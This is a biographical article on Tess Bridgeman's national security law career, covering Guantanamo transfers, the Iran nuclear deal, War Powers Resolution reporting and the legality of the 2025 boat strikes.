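# Tess Bridgeman: A Career in National Security Law and Its Path to Military AI

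## Legal training and the State Department, to 2014

Tess Bridgeman is an American national security lawyer who worked in the State Department and in Barack Obama's White House. She is now co-editor-in-chief of Just Security, an online forum on law, rights and security, and a senior fellow at New York University's Reiss Center on Law and Security. Military use of AI is a small part of her work. *Tess Bridgeman*, her biography page at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), lists 37 selected publications. One concerns AI, and most of the others are about war powers and the use of force.

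National security law covers the domestic and international rules on war, detention, intelligence, sanctions and related executive powers. Lawyers in the field usually have to work with both kinds of rule at once. US administrations, for example, have relied on a statute, the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force, to hold prisoners captured in Afghanistan. They also have to take account of international humanitarian law (also called the law of armed conflict), which governs conduct in armed conflict.

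Bridgeman worked at two government institutions, the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser and the National Security Council (NSC). Lawyers in the Office of the Legal Adviser advise on international law and on the department's own work. The NSC is the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy among US agencies, and it has its own legal staff.

### Education and early posts

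Before turning to law, Bridgeman earned a bachelor's degree at Stanford in June 2003 in human biology and international health and development, Stanford News reported that winter. She turned down a Marshall scholarship, which pays for graduate study in Britain, for a Rhodes scholarship to Oxford. The Rhodes committee picked two Stanford candidates that year from 963 American applicants, according to Stanford Magazine's *Students Remind Me Why I Love This Job*. By then she held a Truman scholarship, a federal award for students heading into public service, and was spending a year at the World Bank on a public service fellowship. She also co-founded a food security and community development organization in Oaxaca, Mexico.

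At the World Bank, Bridgeman worked as a consultant for the Inspection Panel, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Tess Bridgeman*. The Panel independently handles complaints from people who believe that a project funded by the bank has harmed them or is likely to. It assesses whether the bank complied with its own operational policies, as Land Portal's *Lessons from The World Bank Inspection Panel Cases* explains. In October 2007, Bridgeman summarized the findings and recommendations of an independent evaluation of the Panel. This work was closer to law than to public health, and she was soon studying law full time.

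Bridgeman studied law at NYU while writing a doctorate in international relations at Oxford. NYU Law's *As co-editor in chief of Just Security, Tess Bridgeman ’10 brings her ...* (2021), an alumni profile and the fullest account of these years, dates both her JD and her doctorate to 2010. Her published biographies don't give her thesis topic. At NYU she held two scholarships, the Root-Tilden-Kern, for students committed to public interest work, and another from the school's Institute for International Law and Justice. She was also a notes editor of the law review and graduated magna cum laude.

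Bridgeman took David Golove's course War, the President, and the Constitution, and told NYU Law that she went back to her notes from it every day in her first government job. She used them to look up habeas litigation (court challenges to the lawfulness of detention), the treatment of detainees, military commissions, and how international and domestic law fit together. The State Department was dealing with these issues in those years because of the prison at Guantánamo Bay.

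Before joining the department, Bridgeman clerked for Judge Thomas Ambro of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Clerks research the law for a judge and help draft opinions. She also worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, which oversees the Justice Department and vets nominees for federal judgeships, but her biographies don't say when. According to the dates in her NYU Law profile, less than seven years passed between her 2010 degrees and her resignation after Donald Trump took office in January 2017, including the clerkship, though NYU Law credits her with almost a decade as a government lawyer.

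### Moving detainees out of Guantanamo

Bridgeman joined the Office of the Legal Adviser as an attorney adviser in its Office of Political-Military Affairs. Her work covered detention, civil and criminal litigation, and the overlap between the law of armed conflict and human rights law. Her first portfolio was the administration's effort to close the detention center at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba. She served as a lawyer for the department's special envoy for the closure, negotiated transfers of detainees to foreign countries, and represented the United States in Guantanamo matters before international bodies. The envoy's job involved as much diplomacy as law. The Forward's *State Department Appoints Lawyer To Oversee Guantanamo Closing* reported that Secretary of State John Kerry praised Cliff Sloan's skill as a negotiator when he appointed Sloan, a Washington lawyer, to the post in 2013.

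In a war between states, an army may hold captured members of the enemy's regular forces until active hostilities end, without assessing whether each one is still dangerous. The rules for civilians are stricter, as Bridgeman (2019) explained on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a state may intern enemy civilians on its own territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary", and an occupying power may do so only for imperative reasons of security. In either case, the state must review the need for internment at least every six months.

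Guantanamo fitted neither model well. The United States regarded itself as at war with al-Qaeda and associated groups, whose members were often hard to identify as combatants and whose war had no foreseeable end. It set up boards to judge whether a detainee still posed a significant threat that only continued detention could contain. But as Bridgeman noted, Washington treated those reviews as discretionary, and not as something humanitarian law required. (Her 2019 article went on to ask whether a predictive algorithm could make such judgments accurately enough to satisfy the law, and she was doubtful.)

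After a decision that a detainee could leave Guantanamo, more steps remained. Bridgeman described them in October 2021, years after leaving government, in Just Security's *What Comes Next After a Guantanamo Detainee’s Habeas Win*. The United States must first satisfy itself that the receiving country will not mistreat the detainee, a duty lawyers call non-refoulement. If his home country passes that test, he goes home, and officials would not generally consider resettling him elsewhere.

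If it fails, diplomats have to find a third country willing to take him, which can take years. The Obama administration's hardest cases were those of 17 Uyghur detainees, Chinese nationals who faced a serious risk of mistreatment or worse if sent back to China. The administration eventually found other countries for all of them, despite Beijing's pressure on potential host governments.

Security concerns can also delay a transfer. When the executive branch has itself decided to release someone, it can insist on assurances from the receiving government first. If that government is slow to provide them, it can delay a departure that everyone in Washington supports. Congress has also used the annual defense act to require the administration to certify certain conditions before a transfer.

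Bridgeman wrote that once a judge has found that the government has no authority to hold a man, it cannot keep him while it negotiates guarantees, and the certification rule has an exception for court-ordered releases. A habeas court decides whether the government has legal grounds for detention, while a review board considers whether release would be safe, whatever the legal grounds. Lawfare, a website on national security law, drew this distinction in its coverage of the case Bridgeman was writing about.

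On October 19, 2021, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the United States was unlawfully holding Assadullah Haroon Gul, one of the last two Afghans at Guantanamo. A review board had recently concluded that Gul could leave. Bridgeman argued that the Biden administration should not appeal. She thought the government's case looked weak because any link between Gul and al-Qaeda seemed remote, the group he had fought with no longer existed, and American troops had left Afghanistan. An appeal might also bring the whole question of Guantanamo detention before the Supreme Court, where an administration that wanted the prison closed would have to argue for keeping people in it. Close Guantánamo, a campaign group, used her argument in its own call for Gul's release.

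Bridgeman was right about where Gul would end up but too hopeful about when. She called his "a straightforward case of repatriation" and thought that the only thing left to arrange with the Taliban was how to land the plane. Gul did not leave until June 24, 2022, about eight months after the ruling. He went by way of Qatar, whose officials handed him to Taliban representatives, according to *Gul v. Biden* (Bradatan, 2022). That a court-ordered release to a willing government took so long makes it easier to see why the discretionary transfers of her State Department years, which also needed assurances and certification, went so slowly.

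### Before the Inter-American Commission

The other half of the portfolio was defending the detentions in international forums while Bridgeman and her colleagues tried to end them. One of these forums, according to NYU Law, was the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a body of the Organization of American States. The Guantanamo prison opened in January 2002, and that March the commission issued precautionary measures, its form of urgent request to a government, to protect the men held there, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Guantanamo* (2022). The commission cannot enforce such requests on the United States, so a US lawyer's task there was to protect the government's legal position and its standing with other countries.

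A hearing on March 12, 2013 is a fair example of the work. The Center for Constitutional Rights, a New York legal organization that represents detainees, and three other groups had requested it in January. According to the Center's *International Human Rights Body Holds Hearing on Unfolding Humanitarian Crisis at Guantánamo* (2013), it was the first time since Obama's re-election that US officials had to answer questions about the Guantánamo prison in a formal public setting. Lawyers for the prisoners testified that indefinite detention had caused severe psychological problems and that many of the men were on hunger strike. One of the lawyers, the law professor Ramzi Kassem, called conditions "dire". The State Department replied that it treated all 166 prisoners humanely and gave them extensive medical care, according to Fox News' *US defends Guantanamo prison to int'l human rights body*.

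Michael Williams, a senior legal adviser at the State Department, told the commission on the government's behalf that the United States detained people only when it was lawful and did not intend to hold anyone longer than necessary. IPS's *U.S. Claims No Indefinite Detention at Guantánamo* (2013) reported this as a claim that there was no indefinite detention. NYU Law does not specify which of the commission's proceedings Bridgeman took part in.

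The exchange reflected a dispute over which body of law should come first, the question Bridgeman specialized in. The commission works from human rights law, under which it is hard to justify holding people for years without charge. The United States argued from the law of armed conflict, under which a state may hold enemy fighters without charge until hostilities end. If that law governs, detention without a release date is not necessarily unlawful. The weakness of this argument is that nobody can say what the end of hostilities would look like in a war against a loose set of armed groups.

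When the commission held another hearing that October, 164 men remained at Guantanamo. The government had already cleared 84 of them to leave, including 56 Yemenis. Obama had announced in May that he was lifting his ban on transfers to Yemen, but the lawyer Omar Farah testified that only two prisoners of any nationality had left since then, and no Yemeni since 2010, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Inter-American Commission Calls for Closure of Guantanamo in Public Hearing*. Farah called this collective punishment on the basis of national origin. Even if one rejects that description, the figures are difficult to reconcile with a promise to hold no one longer than necessary. For someone in Bridgeman's job, the two halves of the portfolio were connected, since each completed transfer left the department with one fewer detention to justify.

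### The front office

In 2013 Bridgeman moved up to the front office of the Office of the Legal Adviser as special assistant to Mary McLeod, the acting Legal Adviser. McLeod, also an NYU graduate, later gave NYU Law the only detailed outside assessment of Bridgeman's work in this period. She called Bridgeman an "absolutely brilliant" legal mind who explained things well in speech and in writing and was pleasant to work with under pressure.

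McLeod had supervised Bridgeman and was speaking to the law school they both attended, so she could be expected to be generous. But she also gave a specific example, crediting Bridgeman with a key role in framing the legal arguments that convinced the White House counsel's office and the NSC to release an ailing detainee from Guantanamo. The State Department could not decide on such a release alone, so its lawyers had to persuade other lawyers and officials, some of whom would have to defend the decision if it went wrong.

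NYU Law does not name the detainee or describe the arguments. Lawfare covered a habeas case that shows the kind of argument available, though nothing connects Bridgeman with it. The prisoner had severe, long-term mental illness and physical illnesses. His lawyers argued that under *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, the Supreme Court's 2004 decision on wartime detention, the government could hold him only to keep him from returning to the battlefield, and that this purpose no longer applied because he was too sick to fight. They added that domestic law and the international law of war both call for sending home detainees too ill to return to the fighting, and that courts should read Congress's 2001 authorization in line with those rules.

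An argument of this kind has an advantage inside government because officials could agree to one release without giving up their legal basis for holding everyone else. It starts from the premise that the United States may detain enemy fighters under the law of armed conflict, and concerns only what that law requires for a man who can no longer fight. The public record does not show whether Bridgeman's own argument took this form.

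After a short time in the front office, she joined the NSC in 2014 as a deputy legal adviser, one of the White House lawyers who advise NSC staff under the NSC Legal Adviser.

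## The White House, 2014 to 2017

At the White House, Bridgeman held three titles: Deputy Legal Adviser to the NSC, Associate Counsel to the President and Special Assistant to the President. They probably describe a single job, because a CV published by the University of Virginia School of Law for Ashley Deeks, a law professor who served under President Biden, lists the same three titles as one post she held in 2021 and 2022.

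An Associate Counsel works in the White House Counsel's office, which advises the president on all kinds of legal matters, and Special Assistant is a rank on the White House staff. NYU Law dates Bridgeman's special assistant title to 2016, two years after she joined the NSC, so it looks like a promotion within the same job. Her biographies don't include the date she became an Associate Counsel.

The head of the NSC's legal office also had a place in the Counsel's office. Mary DeRosa, NSC Legal Adviser from 2009 to 2011, was also a Deputy Counsel to the President, according to the biographical note to DeRosa (2018), her article on national security lawyering. John Eisenberg held both titles under Donald Trump, as the Trump White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces Key Additions* shows. The arrangement keeps the president's general lawyers informed about national security questions.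 The Clinton White House's *Legal Advisor* described the NSC legal office as working "in coordination with the White House Counsel" to advise the president and the national security adviser on US law, treaties and customary international law (rules that arise from states' consistent practice).

The NSC's legal office is tiny. *National Security Lawyering in the Post-War Era* (Hathaway, 2021) reports "just a handful" of lawyers there, compared with about 10,000 in the Defense Department, roughly 80 of them in its general counsel's office. Each NSC lawyer therefore had to cover many subjects. Bridgeman's portfolio, according to her Reiss Center biography, included the use of force and international humanitarian law, counterterrorism, human rights, international criminal law, foreign aid, sanctions, the United Nations and other international organizations, and policy on the Middle East and North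 Africa. Her biography on the Red Cross committee's blog adds diplomatic and consular law, and names the conflicts in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Libya.

### How a legal question reached the president

Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor, worked for the Pentagon's general counsel in 2014 and 2015, when Bridgeman was at the NSC. Hathaway's article draws on that experience and on interviews with other government lawyers.

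Most legal questions never reached the White House. A Pentagon lawyer who handled Syria, for example, talked to the department's Syria desk at least once a day and could deal with routine proposals alone because the law on them was settled. A plan that raised a new legal issue almost always went to the Lawyers Group. Its regular members were the chief lawyers of the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and the NSC Legal Adviser. Treasury lawyers could join when the subject was financial sanctions.

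Sometimes the agency in charge of an issue brought it to the lawyers' group. At other times several members faced the same question at once because each was advising officials on a policy the NSC was already considering. A policy proposal went first to the Deputies Committee, made up of the agencies' second-ranking officials, then to their bosses in the Principals Committee, and finally to the NSC itself, chaired by the president. The lawyers, who conferred mostly by secure video, tried to keep pace with these meetings, though they sometimes got the papers only hours beforehand.

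The NSC Legal Adviser convened the group and led its discussions but could not decide the outcome. *Deliberative Constitutionalism in the National Security Setting* (DeRosa and Regan, 2018) explains that the president may overrule a cabinet officer on a point of law, but the NSC staff has no such authority of its own. The lawyers had to persuade each other, and most of all, usually, the representative of the Office of Legal Counsel, which can give the executive branch a definitive reading of domestic law if an agency formally asks for one. Such a request could be slow and divisive, and taking a dispute between lawyers to the president would have reflected badly on all of them. When they could not agree, they might set the question aside or answer only the part they agreed on.

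The lawyers often produced what they called a "non-paper", an unsigned and often undated summary of a few pages with few or no footnotes. The NSC Legal Adviser could use it to tell a meeting what the agencies' lawyers jointly thought. By the time a proposal reached the president, according to Hathaway, the group had usually taken a position on whether it was lawful and suggested ways around any legal problem. The lawyers thus affected the president's options, and did not merely approve or reject a finished plan. Bridgeman told NYU Law that she liked this side of government work, in which policymakers ask lawyers "how to get from point A to point B using the law".

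The group also dealt with what the United States would say in public about the law. Before US officials appeared at a UN human rights body such as the Committee Against Torture, State Department lawyers drafted a position on each topic they expected to come up and sent the drafts to the other agencies. One such appearance, in 2014, led to a dispute that The New York Times reported. Human rights was in Bridgeman's portfolio, but the published accounts don't record whether she worked on this case or what she did in the Lawyers Group. The NSC Legal Adviser was the regular member, and members often brought lawyers who knew the subject, so a deputy with her portfolio would have been an obvious person to bring.

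Hathaway thinks the process was the most serious attempt by any administration to bring law into these decisions, but that it was still inadequate. The lawyers worked in secret and built each decision on earlier secret ones, so their view of the law could end up far from how outside scholars and other governments understood it. Efforts at openness may have made this worse. The New York Times and the American Civil Liberties Union sued successfully for the release of a Justice Department memo on killing Anwar al-Aulaqi, a US citizen. Hathaway thinks agencies probably then became warier of asking for formal written opinions and relied more on unsigned papers.

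DeRosa and Regan are more favorable. They argue that disagreement between agencies partly makes up for the lack of outside scrutiny. Defense Department lawyers tend to think about military operations, and State Department lawyers about how other countries will react. Anyone who persists with a weak argument loses the group's respect. DeRosa ran these meetings for two years, so she knows how they worked and has some reason to think well of them. But rivalry between agencies is a safeguard only when they want different things, because if they all want to go ahead, nobody has much reason to attack a convenient legal theory.

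The process also depended on the president's willingness to use it. Hathaway saw many signs that the first Trump administration often ignored or bypassed the group. Bridgeman discussed the same change in 2019 on the American Society of International Law podcast episode *How Does International Law Get Incorporated into Presidential Decision-Making?* The society gave the example of Trump's Twitter video announcing that US forces would leave Syria, which confused allies and led his own advisers to disagree publicly.

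### The Iran nuclear deal

The Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), is the only part of Bridgeman's White House work with any specifics on the public record. Iran concluded the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on July 14, 2015. Iran agreed to reduce its nuclear stockpile, limit its production of nuclear material and accept strict monitoring in exchange for relief from nuclear-related sanctions. According to NYU Law, Bridgeman was the White House's lawyer on the deal for the last year of negotiation and the first full year of implementation, and it is among the work she is proudest of.

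Her biographies add little beyond the fact that she also worked on oversight of the deal. They don't say whether she attended the talks, which provisions she worked on or what she advised about the deal's legal form. Much of her NSC work was secret, and although NYU Law quotes Mary McLeod on Bridgeman's time at the State Department, it quotes no colleague on her time at the White House. The legal problems the administration faced are much easier to identify than the ones Bridgeman solved.

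One problem was what kind of agreement the Iran deal should be. *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service report from May 2018, describes the options. A treaty binds the country and needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement is also binding, but the president makes it without that vote, relying on a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. A political commitment has no legal force, though breaking it may have political consequences. The Obama administration treated the Iran deal as a political commitment. Nobody signed it, and its text refers to "voluntary measures".

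On July 20, 2015, the UN Security Council complicated this by unanimously passing Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal. The paragraphs that ended the UN's earlier sanctions were clearly binding. Another paragraph "calls upon" all countries to support the deal, and lawyers disagree about whether those words create an obligation. If they do, the United States had a legal duty to support an agreement it described as voluntary. The Congressional Research Service concluded there may be no definitive answer.

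In May 2015, while the talks were still going on, Congress secured a role for itself by passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which barred the president from waiving sanctions until Congress had had time to examine the agreement. The administration submitted the text, more than 150 pages with its annexes, on July 19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2015). Opponents had until September 17 to enact a resolution of disapproval, which would have required enough votes to override a veto, and they did not succeed. This process was much easier for the administration than a treaty vote, because a treaty needs 67 senators in favor if all 100 vote, while the deal could go ahead even if most of Congress opposed it.

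The deal took effect in October 2015, but most of the sanctions relief began on January 16, 2016, known as Implementation Day, after international inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed nuclear steps. The American relief mainly concerned secondary sanctions, which discourage foreign companies from doing business with Iran, rather than primary sanctions, which restrict business that involves Americans or American goods. Obama revoked all or part of five executive orders. Other sanctions were in statutes that he could not repeal, so the administration used waivers that Congress had written into those laws. The waivers lasted between 120 days and a year, depending on the statute, and had to be renewed repeatedly.

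The first full year of implementation therefore brought steady legal work. Besides the waivers, the Review Act required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was fully carrying out the deal, had not committed a material breach that remained uncured, and had done nothing that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons program. The president also had to certify that suspending sanctions was vital to US security and proportionate to the steps Iran was taking. Without a certification, Congress could use a fast-track procedure to restore the sanctions.

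The UN sanctions could return through their own process, known as snapback. If a party to the deal reported serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the United States could bring the sanctions back even if Russia and China objected.

### Should it have been a treaty?

Critics said a commitment of this size should have gone to the Senate. *Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that the administration's early choices contributed to the deal's failure and to the American exit. Obama did not submit the deal as a treaty or arrange in advance for Congress to approve it afterwards, and he settled for an unsigned political commitment.

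In November 2015, the State Department answered a letter from Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, who had asked why the Iran deal had no signatures. *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment* (Weybrecht, 2015) quotes the reply, in which the department wrote that the United States had long used political commitments to deal with sensitive problems. The department said the deal's success would depend on verification and on Iran's knowledge that Washington could restore and increase its sanctions, not on whether the deal was binding or signed.

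That is a reasonable answer to the worry that Iran would cheat, but not to the risk that a later American president would withdraw, as some Republican candidates were already promising to do. David Golove, whose course Bridgeman had relied on in her first government job, thought they would face a legal obstacle. He and Bruce Ackerman argued in The Atlantic that the deal was comparable to agreements that Congress had authorized, such as the one on the International Monetary Fund. In its letter, the State Department undercut their argument by saying that the deal was not an executive agreement at all, as Opinio Juris' *State Department Confirms that Senators Rubio and Cotton were Right* (2015) pointed out. Weybrecht's explanation, which is hard to fault, is that Obama had used discretion that existing statutes gave to any president, so his successor could use the same discretion to reverse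 his decisions.

A treaty would have been harder to leave, but perhaps not much harder. Presidents have claimed for about a century that they may withdraw from treaties without asking Congress, and the courts have declined to rule on that claim. More fundamentally, a treaty did not have enough votes. In Weybrecht's account, Obama knew that Congress would not change the law to bind later presidents and "settled for what he could get". Insisting on a treaty would very probably have meant no deal. Some critics would have preferred that, but that is a different complaint from saying that the lawyers chose the wrong form.

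In October 2017 Trump refused to certify the Iran nuclear deal, saying the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran was doing. Bridgeman, by then out of government, published two articles about the dispute that month, including one on how Congress should respond, according to the list at CISAC. On May 8, 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, although his administration had not accused Iran of an uncorrected breach. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, promised to keep to the deal as long as Iran still got its economic benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*.

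Snapback remained available after the United States left the deal. European members used it to restore the UN sanctions on September 28, 2025, which effectively ended the agreement (Carnegie Endowment, *An Obituary for the JCPOA*, 2025). The deal formally expired that October, and Iran declared itself free of its limits (Oelofse, *Iran says it's no longer bound by nuclear deal limits*, 2025).

The argument about Congress's role resumed in June 2026, when the second Trump administration reached an interim agreement meant to end its war with Iran. Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026) reported that senators of both parties demanded a review and that the law gave Congress 30 days from receiving the text to vote on disapproval. Trump said he was willing to send it, according to The Straits Times' *Lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal* (2026). Arab News' *US Senate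 rejects resolution to halt the Iran war* (2026) reported that the Senate voted down such a resolution that September.

Bridgeman's part in the deal ended in January 2017, about a year after Implementation Day. She resigned when Trump took office, as political appointees customarily do.

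## Just Security, the Reiss Center and war powers, 2017 to 2026

Bridgeman began teaching at Stanford in 2017 and started research at the Reiss Center in 2018. She joined Just Security as a senior editor in 2019 and became co-editor-in-chief in June 2020, according to NYU Law. She is also a visiting scholar at the Reiss Center and an affiliate of CISAC. She lectures at Berkeley Law and sits on the Executive Council of the American Society of International Law.

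Ryan Goodman, an NYU law professor, founded Just Security and edits it with Bridgeman. It publishes articles and a podcast, and its writers include former officials, academics, civil society lawyers and people directly affected by security policies, according to its podcast page for *Murder on the High Seas Part III*. Bridgeman told NYU Law that the job lets her work with experts on many subjects to "help inform the public and shape the debate". She also writes for the site, often with Goodman, so its coverage of war powers is not an independent check on her views.

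Just Security was part of the Reiss Center in 2021. It probably still is, since the University of Reading lists NYU School of Law as the publisher of *Unlawful orders and killing shipwrecked survivors* (2025), a Just Security article by Bridgeman, Goodman and the law professor Michael Schmitt.

### The War Powers Resolution

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973. The war in Vietnam had begun with presidents sending military advisers, and during it Nixon had hidden a bombing campaign in Cambodia from Congress. Bridgeman's *War Powers Resolution Reporting* (2020) explains how the statute works.

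Unless Congress has declared war, a president must report to it within 48 hours of doing any of three things:

- sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent;
- sending forces equipped for combat into another country's territory, airspace or waters, with a few exceptions;
- substantially enlarging a combat-equipped force that is already in another country.

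Only the first of these starts a 60-day limit, after which the president must stop using the forces unless Congress has authorized the operation. The president can take another 30 days by certifying in writing that force is still necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution*. A president cannot avoid the deadline by failing to report, because the 60-day period also runs from the date a report was due.

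In 1973 Congress also gave itself the power to end a military operation by a simple majority of both houses, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down such legislative vetoes in an unrelated case, *INS v. Chadha*, in 1983. Congress now has to pass a law to end an operation, which in practice takes two-thirds of both houses because the president can veto it.

The Resolution does not define "hostilities". The House committee that worked on it meant the word to include a confrontation with no shots fired yet but a clear danger of armed conflict. Since Gerald Ford's presidency, the executive branch has preferred a much narrower meaning, under which US forces must be actively exchanging fire with enemy units.

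### What the reports show

Bridgeman created the War Powers Resolution Reporting Project at the Reiss Center and published it in January 2020. The project is a public database of every unclassified 48-hour report. She was its lead author and researcher, and NYU law students worked with her.

The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Methodology* describes how the researchers turned presidents' letters into data. They chose one main purpose for each report from a fixed list that included evacuation, rescue, stabilization and responding to a threat. They also recorded the place, the type of enemy, the military activity, the expected duration, and the authority the president claimed under US and international law. Presidents rarely specify which of the three triggers applies, so the researchers usually had to infer it, and noted when they did. Another researcher then checked the whole dataset,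 and experts with executive branch experience checked parts of it.

The researchers followed the executive branch's reading of contested words such as "hostilities" as far as they could. This makes it harder for a president's lawyers to dismiss the results, but it also means that the count of hostilities is probably too low by the standard of the 1973 Congress.

The database held 105 reports at the end of 2019 and more than 120 by July 2025. It leaves out classified reports and covert operations. It also misses much of the fighting under the 2001 authorization, because the executive branch believes operations Congress has approved don't need new 48-hour reports.

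In 97 of the first 105 reports, the president relied on his constitutional authority alone. Many of these were uncontroversial, since 37 reports concerned evacuations, rescues or the protection of Americans and their property. Bridgeman was more concerned about the 38 reports that involved actual or imminent hostilities. In 34 of them the president cited no statute, and 17 of those 34 described humanitarian, stabilization or advisory missions. She considers such missions outside the core of presidential power, which she defines as repelling sudden attacks and protecting Americans. The UN Security Council had authorized seven of the 17 missions and host governments had consented to six more, but neither replaces a vote in Congress.

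The Resolution's record looks better on major wars. The 1991 Gulf War, the war that followed the September 11 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq all began with congressional authorization. Bridgeman thought the 60-day clock might have deterred presidents from starting major wars alone, but she said she could not prove it from her data.

The reports do little to help Congress enforce the deadline. Only President Ford cited the hostilities clause, in 1975, when he reported the rescue of the ship *Mayaguez* from Cambodian forces. In 17 of the 38 hostilities reports, the operation was over within two days. In 19 of the other 21, the president indicated only that the operation would last as long as the mission required. After the first report on an operation, the president need not report to Congress again for six months, which is four months after the 60 days run out.

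Some presidents have also restarted the clock. During the "Tanker War" of 1987 and 1988, when the US Navy protected shipping in the Persian Gulf, Ronald Reagan sent six reports on clashes with Iran over almost ten months. He treated each clash as a separate incident with its own 60-day clock.

### Testimony to the House Rules Committee

On March 23, 2021, Bridgeman presented these findings at a House hearing on reforming the Resolution. In *Prepared Testimony to the Committee on Rules*, Bridgeman (2021) argued that presidents had gained so much power because the executive branch judged its own limits and relied mainly on its own precedents. Each operation then became a precedent for a slightly bolder one.

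She also criticized the administration she had served. She told the committee that she had been "deeply involved" in a legal process that took these questions seriously, but that Obama had still expanded the claimed power to use force "operation by operation". Her examples included the bombing of Libya in 2011 and the 2014 decision that the 2001 authorization covered the Islamic State, which was then openly fighting al-Qaeda. She also said that some government legal offices asked only whether an operation was "legally available", not what the best reading of the law was. In the hardest cases, this could mean accepting any argument that was not frivolous. Her view of the process is harsher than DeRosa and Regan's.

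Two months into Joe Biden's presidency, she also criticized his first 48-hour report. It did not name the militias that US forces had struck in Syria, although a Pentagon press release had named two.

Bridgeman proposed six reforms. She wanted Congress to specify when a president may act alone, limiting this to repelling attacks and protecting or rescuing Americans. She wanted it to define hostilities to include drone strikes, cyberattacks and intermittent fighting. She also wanted it to shorten the 60-day clock, though to no less than two weeks, and to cut off funding automatically when the clock expired. Her draft text set the cut-off at 20 days. The other two reforms were reports at least weekly during hostilities and the repeal of old force authorizations, with any replacement expiring after three years at most.

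The automatic cut-off is the most important of these because the president would need a majority in Congress to continue, whereas Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to stop a president. Officials who kept spending after the cut-off would also break the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids them to spend more than Congress has provided.

One difficulty is that presidents have strong reasons to veto such a law, as Nixon did in 1973. Another, which Bridgeman pointed out, is that without a clear definition of hostilities, the executive could claim that an operation did not qualify. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, still describes the Resolution as little more than a minimal reporting framework.

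### The boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, US forces destroyed a small boat off Venezuela, killing 11 people, according to Just Security's timeline. Trump said the people aboard were smuggling drugs for Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that his administration had designated a terrorist organization.

Trump sent Congress a 48-hour report two days later. Bridgeman's project, in the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Report 20250904A* (2025), coded it as a report of hostilities, though Trump had not cited the hostilities clause. He claimed authority under the Constitution alone and described the strike as self-defense, arguing that some governments in the region could not or would not deal with the threat from their territory. He said he could not yet know how far the operations would go or how long they would last.

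Bridgeman discussed the strike on the Just Security podcast within a week. That December, she, Schmitt and Goodman set out the legal case against the campaign in Just Security's *Expert Q&A on U.S. Military Actions in Venezuela and Boat Strikes* (2025). They wrote that the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defense only against an armed attack that is under way or imminent. Drug trafficking alone is not an armed attack, so the self-defense claim would fail even if all the administration's facts were right.

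The more permissive rules of wartime would still have applied if the United States had been in an armed conflict with the cartels, but that requires an organized armed group and protracted, intense violence between it and the state. The cartels are organized, but not to fight the United States, and owning guns for other crimes does not make them armed groups in the legal sense. A government also cannot add up the violence of several gangs to reach the required level unless they are fighting it jointly. The authors accepted that the American strikes alone might in theory become intense enough, but there would still be no armed conflict as long as the cartels were not such groups.

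Outside an armed conflict, peacetime law allows a state to kill only in narrow circumstances, such as to stop an imminent threat to life, and only when less extreme means would not work. The authors concluded that the strikes were extrajudicial killings under human rights law and murder under US law. They pointed to the Coast Guard as an alternative, which in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 had intercepted more than 500,000 pounds of cocaine without killing anyone.

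They added that even in wartime, merely carrying drugs would not make a civilian a lawful target. It would also be illegal to kill shipwrecked survivors, as US forces reportedly did in a second strike on September 2. The Pentagon's law of war manual cites an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal one.

Although Bridgeman specialized in war powers, she did not want Trump to ask Congress to authorize the strikes. She reasoned that a vote could not make them lawful because it could not create an armed attack or an armed conflict where none existed.

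The administration rejected both parts of this argument. According to Lawfare, it told Congress that the president had determined the country was in a "noninternational armed conflict" with the groups because of the cumulative effect of their hostile acts. It also claimed self-defense at the UN Security Council.

Officials told The Intercept (2025) that a classified opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel was meant to protect service members from prosecution and treated the drugs as lawful targets because they earned money for the cartels. In a later memo on Venezuela, the office extended similar reasoning to people, arguing that civilians who assist in "war-sustaining activities" take a direct part in hostilities. Just Security noted that the office cited no authority for this.

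The argument about the cargo has some basis. The United States has claimed for decades that it may attack property that finances an enemy's war effort, and one of the Q&A's three authors agrees, though most international lawyers do not. But this rule applies only during an armed conflict, so it cannot help show that one exists. The administration still has to explain how selling drugs amounts to an attack.

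Bridgeman was a political appointee of a Democratic president, and readers may want to allow for that when she criticizes Trump. But many others share her view on this question. Corn and Watkin (2025), in *Attacking Drug Boats*, call the self-defense and armed conflict claims "inherently defective" and describe the legal condemnation as nearly unanimous. Exceptions include American Affairs' *The Case for U.S. Self-Defense against Narcoterrorism*.

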